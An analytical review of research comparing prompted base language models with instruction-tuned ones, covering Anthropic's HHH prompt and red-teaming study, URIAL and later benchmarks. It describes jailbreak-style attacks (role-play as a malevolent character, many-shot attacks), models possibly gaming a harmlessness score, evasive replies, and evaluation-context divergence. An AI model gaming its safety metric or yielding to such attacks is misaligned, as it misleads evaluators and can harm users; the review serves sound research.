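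| Rejection sampling | No clear trend, hardest to attack | Flat, safest overall |
| RLHF | No clear trend | Safer with size, equal to rejection sampling at 52 billion |

Ganguli and colleagues write in the abstract that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale". Only the harmlessness score supports this, as red teamers did not report less success against larger RLHF models. The researchers point out in a footnote that RLHF trains a model to raise that kind of score. A large model might therefore just be better at raising it.

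Three reviewers re-rated a sample of the attacks, and agreement among them and the original attackers was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But random disagreement should mostly average out over more than 2,000 attacks for each model size. Ratings between 0 and 4 have a standard deviation of at most 2, so the average would have a standard error of at most about 0.04 if the attacks were independent. The error would be larger here because a few people made most of the attacks, but probably not large enough to hide a strong trend.

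Workers may also have adjusted their standards. Someone who has spent ten minutes failing to provoke a bad reply may count a mildly rude one as a success. The ratings would then hide a real improvement. The researchers could have settled this by having reviewers rate conversations with RLHF models of all three sizes without knowing which was which, but they collected reviews only for the 52-billion-parameter prompted and RLHF models.

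Other explanations for the trend seem less likely, because the main results held when the researchers adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the stated plan, and the website the worker came from.

The RLHF models were probably more vulnerable than the crowdworkers' attacks showed. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model complied when they asked it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that the dataset does not contain. The model with rejection sampling was the hardest for the crowdworkers to attack successfully, but the researchers thought this was often because it avoided the question.

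### Why the prompt had looked stronger in 2021

The result for the prompted model surprised Ganguli and colleagues because Askell and colleagues had found that the HHH prompt reduced toxicity in large models. Ganguli's group suggested that the results differed because a fixed set of sentence openings is less adversarial than a person who reads each reply and adapts. This explanation is probably right, but the experiments also had different baselines.

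In the 2021 toxicity test, the unprompted model received only the start of a sentence, whereas the "plain" model of 2022 already had one conversation in its input. Ganguli and colleagues therefore measured the effect of adding 13 more conversations. Anthropic's raters in 2021 had also found only a small benefit from those extra conversations. If most of the benefit of prompting comes from the first conversation, the plain model of 2022 already had it.

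The results for the plain models support this. Given one example conversation, they did not become easier to attack as they grew, whereas base models given toxic sentences to continue had become more toxic with size. Putting a base model in a conversation seems to prevent much of that increase, as Google's LaMDA results had suggested.

The 2021 test also favoured the prompted model because its request for something "non-toxic" matched the behaviour that the prompt encouraged. An attacker wants the opposite behaviour, and the HHH prompt has no examples of refusing dangerous requests. It shows only a polite assistant that almost always does what the user asks. A model that copies this pattern might help an attacker more readily, which could explain why the plain model appeared slightly less harmful than the prompted one at 52 billion parameters. The difference appeared only in the harmlessness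 score, and Ganguli and colleagues called it counter-intuitive.

On the written questions of 2021, a model only had to give the better of two ready-made replies a higher score. In a live attack, it has to write a safe reply every time, because the attacker succeeds with a single harmful one. For example, a prompt might lower the chance of a harmful reply from 30% to 20%. If an attacker sees two replies in each of four turns, and the eight replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply falls only from 94% to 83%, so the improvement looks much smaller when the worst reply decides the score.

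None of this explains why the prompt's effect did not grow with size under attack. In-context learning may also help the attacker. A larger model learns more from the prompt's 14 conversations, but it also learns more from the current conversation, which moves a little further towards harm each time the worker continues from the worse reply. The two effects could cancel, though neither Anthropic paper tests this. Later work listed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) offers some support. It studied attacks that fill the input with many examples of bad behaviour, and found that larger models needed fewer examples before the attacks succeeded.

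The claim that prompting helps larger models more therefore holds for the 2021 tests in which the user was neutral or wanted a good answer, though doubts about wording apply to some of them. It does not extend to the 2022 experiment, in which people tried to defeat the prompt. There, adding 13 conversations made almost no difference at 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Any growing benefit like the 2021 reduction in toxicity should have been visible, because most of that reduction appeared at 13 billion parameters and above, and two of the 2022 models were in that range.

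## Prompted base models against tuned models since 2023

In late 2023, Meta's largest Llama 2 base model, given a prompt with three examples, performed as well as its tuned version on single questions. Prompting did less well in later comparisons, especially with small models and on questions that continued a conversation. These comparisons also only partly support Anthropic's 2021 finding that prompts help larger models more. The benefit grew with model size for safety, but not clearly for the quality of ordinary answers.

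### A prompt with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned model write answers and looked up each token in the base model's ranking of likely next tokens. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the tuned model's choice was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

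This makes tuning look like a small change, but the base model was always given the tuned model's answer so far. The hard part for a base model is starting an answer, and almost any language model will go on to answer the question after an opening like "Thank you for asking! The".

Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt for base models called URIAL. It contains a few lines of instructions and three examples, and its 671 words make it about a seventh as long as the HHH prompt. The sample answers imitate ChatGPT's style, often with a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly ending. In one example, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests better options, a kind of refusal that the HHH prompt does not include.

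The researchers tested URIAL on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the others for safety. Human annotators who compared pairs of answers agreed with the automatic judges 87.8% of the time. In the table, "quality" is the average of the five scores for ordinary answers, and "no examples" means a base model with only a template that marks the question and the answer:

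| Model | Quality, no examples | Quality, URIAL | Quality, tuned | Safety, no examples | Safety, URIAL | Safety, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 3.16 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.70 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

The prompt raised quality by 1.18 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.00 at 70 billion. The gain may have been smaller at 70 billion because scores could not exceed 5. The prompt closed 64% of the distance to 5 for the small model and 77% for the large one. The gain in safety grew with model size, both in points and as a share of the distance to 5.

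The prompted 70-billion-parameter model also scored slightly higher on quality than the tuned one. For Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the prompted version scored 0.20 higher. Lin and colleagues concluded that SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed when the base model is good.

The use of GPT-4 as the judge is a reason for caution, because it was scoring answers that copied the style of OpenAI's own chatbots. Answer length does not explain the result, since the prompted 70-billion-parameter model averaged 171 words per answer and the tuned one averaged 258. The tuned Llama 2 was also an unusually cautious model to compare against, and refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

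The instructions with one example did nearly as well as the full prompt. At 70 billion parameters, the average over all six scores was 3.33 with no examples, 4.62 with one and 4.74 with three. This supports Anthropic's 2021 finding that raters saw little benefit from the prompt's conversations after the first.

### Follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers used the developers' own tuned models for comparison, and OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4:

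| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first questions, the tuned model's lead over the prompted base model shrank with size in both Llama families. The drop in Llama 3 was only from 1.45 to 1.25 points, which is well within the noise for 80 questions. On follow-ups, the lead shrank with size in Llama 2 but grew from 2.77 to 3.42 points in Llama 3. These scores don't show whether the prompt helped larger base models more, because Zhao and colleagues did not test the smaller and larger base models without it.

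Much of the difference between the two families comes from Meta's tuning. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while the prompted model's fell from 7.11 to 6.40. Lin and colleagues had compared their prompt with relatively weak tuned models, and by 2024 the same prompt was being compared with stronger ones.

The URIAL prompt caused part of the trouble with follow-ups, because each of its examples ends after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original prompt and added three new two-exchange examples, the score rose to 6.71, closing more than half the gap with the tuned model, which scored 7.73. Several conversations in the HHH prompt run over many turns, so it might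 have done better than URIAL on follow-ups.

How a model picks its words also mattered a great deal. With URIAL's settings, which always choose the most likely token after a penalty for repetition, Mistral's newer 7-billion-parameter base model scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. Random sampling lowered the base model's score, while the tuned model did about equally well under every setting. Scores with the URIAL prompt stayed high under most settings, but not when the model sampled from all possible tokens at full randomness.

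Anthropic ran every model in its 2022 RLHF comparison without top-p sampling. If the temperature was also high, the distilled models were running under the conditions in which URIAL performed worst. The nearly constant gain from RLHF that Anthropic reported may therefore be partly due to these sampling settings.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the examples separately and found that the answers alone worked almost as well as the full examples. Llama 3.1 scored 6.95 on first questions with the full examples, 6.83 with only the answers and 4.48 with only the questions. Pairing questions with answers to different questions lowered the score to 5.69, below the 6.25 that the model reached with no examples.

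Adding random high-quality examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Searching for examples that raised the MT-Bench score worked better, taking the base Llama 3.1 model from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. Because the search used MT-Bench, part of that improvement may not carry over to other questions. Still, OpenAI chose its 2022 prompted baseline from only four candidates, and a longer search would probably have made it harder to beat.

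The developers' tuned models had also been trained on far more examples than a prompt can hold. To separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data, Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and SFT using the same examples. For Llama 3.1 with 3 to 30 examples, prompting gave better answers to first questions. SFT needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompt, but it was better on follow-ups throughout. A tuned model's lead on single questions may therefore come mostly from its additional data. The experiment used models of only one size class, so it is unclear whether the number of examples needed changes with model size.

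*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) compared prompting, SFT and Meta's chat models at all three available sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). On MT-Bench, prompting did worse than SFT at the two smaller sizes and better at 70 billion. This agrees with the other Llama 2 results, in which tuning's lead shrank as models grew.

The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter chat model beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the prompted large model won by 7.11 to 6.53. The two studies used the same test and model family, so the prompt or the settings must account for most of the disagreement. A different prompt could also change the result behind OpenAI's claim that a small tuned model beats a much larger prompted one.

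### Smaller models and longer prompts

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, ran URIAL on a small and a medium-sized model from each of two families. They used the questions and the scales of Lin and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Quality, no examples | Quality, URIAL | Quality, tuned | Safety, no examples | Safety, URIAL | Safety, tuned |
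|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |
| EuroLLM, 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

Ponce and Etchegoyhen concluded that smaller models benefit less from prompting. Their scores show that prompted models lag further behind tuned ones when the models are small. The tuned Llama led the prompted one by 1.50 points at 1 billion parameters and by 0.77 at 8 billion.

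But the prompt raised the small models' scores more than the large models' scores, by 0.71 against 0.40 points for Llama and 1.28 against 0.49 for EuroLLM. As a share of the gap between the base model's score and 5, the gain was almost the same for small and large models, at 24% and 26% for Llama and 39% and 40% for EuroLLM. These results weaken the claim that prompts help larger models more on ordinary questions, though two models per family is little evidence against a trend that Anthropic measured over seven sizes.

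On safety, the gain from prompting rose from 1.12 to 2.84 points for Llama and from 0.35 to 2.90 for EuroLLM. Ponce and Etchegoyhen warned that the small base models' scores may be unreliable because their answers were so poor, and a judge may well count nonsense as safe. But the prompted models also became much safer with size, a comparison that doesn't use the base models' scores. This agrees with Anthropic's 2021 results on harmlessness, although the URIAL prompt includes an example of refusing.

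The tuned EuroLLM with 1.7 billion parameters was less safe than the prompted one. The researchers suggested this was because its developers, unlike Meta with Llama, had not trained it on preferences. Whether a tuned model beats a prompted one can therefore depend on how it was tuned.

Longer prompts helped the larger Llama model more. The 8-billion-parameter model trailed its tuned version by 0.76 points with 3 examples and by 0.48 with 12. The 1-billion-parameter model did best with 6 examples and trailed its tuned version by more with 12 than with 3. Anthropic's researchers had blamed their long prompt for confusing small models, and this result is direct evidence for that explanation. The EuroLLM results fit the explanation less well, since the small model also gained a little from 12 examples.

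Average scores also don't show how many answers were unusable. With URIAL, 13.4% of the smallest Llama model's answers never ended or contained code the user had not asked for, compared with 23.75% without examples.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a test similar to Anthropic's, in which a model chose between two ready-made replies. It measured how often Qwen2.5 models gave the better reply a higher likelihood. Tuned models did better than base models at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but the differences at 0.5 and 1.5 billion could be due to chance. This hints that the gain from tuning grows with model size. However, the base models had no assistant prompt, so a prompt alone might have produced some of that gain.

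None of these studies repeats Anthropic's 2021 design, which used one fixed prompt and a long series of matched base models, and no other published study seems to. The 2026 studies of on-policy context distillation compared prompting with training, but they started from instruction-tuned models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared prompted base models with tuned versions at 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it studied how similar the models' answers are. Its prompts came in two forms, one with lists and bold type and one without. Applying the same control to URIAL would show how much of its score comes from formatting.

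### Base models that may already know the role

Web text has contained ChatGPT's answers since late 2022, which would complicate any attempt to repeat the 2021–2022 comparisons with newer base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) states that training on other models' outputs "cannot be excluded" for base models such as Llama and Mistral. Its researchers preferred davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as a relatively clean example.

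Chatbot text in pretraining could explain why Mistral's base model did so well with no examples in Zhao and colleagues' tests. It could also change the trend with size. If large models learn the assistant role better during pretraining, scores without a prompt will rise faster with size, and the prompt will appear to help large models less. That would produce the shrinking gains on ordinary questions even if large models still made better use of a prompt.

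Base models also differ from one another. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen 3 base models write orderly numbered lists and keep to a role, while Llama 3 base models repeat definitions or echo the question. A comparison across families would mix such differences with the effect of size. Test questions may also have been in a base model's training data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such contamination confounded many early experiments on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 and can make benchmark scores rise even when the training rewards are random.

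A base model can learn some parts of the assistant role without chatbot text, though. In a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, a co-author described a test of Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model whose training text dates from 2020. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant", it refused 13% of harmful requests. With a two-sentence introduction describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of the refusals were incompetent. The introduction does not mention refusing, so the model must have learned to connect politeness with refusal from ordinary text.

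*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of tuned models that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. When researchers pushed base models along this direction, the models began to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. Models seem to acquire the idea of being an AI later, in tuning. This also supports the 2021 view that a prompt mostly selects a character the model already has, and suggests that newer pretraining text has made that character easier to find without creating it.

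### Tuning that teaches reasoning and tool use

The HHH prompt and InstructGPT's training had roughly the same purpose, to make a model respond helpfully to a request. Developers now also use tuning to teach long reasoning. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three models that the developers of OLMo 3 made from the same 7-billion-parameter base: one tuned for explicit reasoning, one tuned for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning without any SFT. A prompt such as URIAL could reasonably compete with the conversational model, but its three examples contain no long reasoning to imitate.

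Lin and colleagues said tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. However, *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* reports that prompting did better than fine-tuning on its tool-use tasks. Those 2024 tests used Llama 2, and the result may not hold for agents that work for hours with many tools.

Some experiments have tried to separate a model's style from its ability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the surface changes that tuning makes to its choice of tokens. These changes were enough for safety and for reducing toxicity, but the model still did worse than the tuned one on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. A prompt should therefore come closest to tuning on safety, as URIAL did in the larger models.

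*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) examines how much extra information a model needs to do a task well. SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 could already perform strongly after pretraining if given enough of this information, and tuning greatly reduced the amount they needed. This is a more exact form of OpenAI's suggestion that training "unlocks" abilities.

Large base models may do well at mathematics when they have enough attempts. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts per problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. On a set of 500 problems, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2%. It raised the score of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, only from 93.8% to 94.2%, since the base model had little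 room to improve.

These figures are weak evidence about tuning in general. The base models used a method that starts each attempt with a different first word, while the tuned models sampled at random. Changing the program that marked the answers shrank one model's gap from 10.8 points to 0.8. In the same paper's results on medical calculations, two unrelated base models have identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error. The figures also allow 20 attempts, which a user who asks once does not get.

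Direct comparisons are also uneven because the base model sees only a few examples, while the tuned model has trained on a large collection. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls this unfair and looks instead at whether the two do well on the same tasks. The unequal comparison is still the useful one for someone choosing between a prompt and a tuned model. The amount and kind of tuning can also vary between models in a family, so a change in the gap between prompted and tuned models may not be caused by model size.

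### Hostile users

No comparable study has followed up the 2022 red-teaming result, in which the HHH prompt gave almost no protection at any model size. Half of the harmful instructions in Lin and colleagues' tests came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, but each model received them as single, fixed messages, and no attacker adapted to its replies.

A pilot study, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), gave the same requests to the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters. Tuning raised the refusal rate by 19 to 34 percentage points and lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 23, depending on whether the text described the situation as a safety evaluation, a real deployment or neither. The base model had no assistant prompt, so the study does not show how much of this protection a prompt could have provided.

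URIAL's near-perfect safety scores in large models probably overstate how well it would resist a determined attacker. An attack usually takes several turns, and on ordinary questions URIAL did worst in later turns. Its prompt includes an example of a refusal, which the HHH prompt lacked. That might help, but in the example the assistant refuses only once, and the user does not argue.
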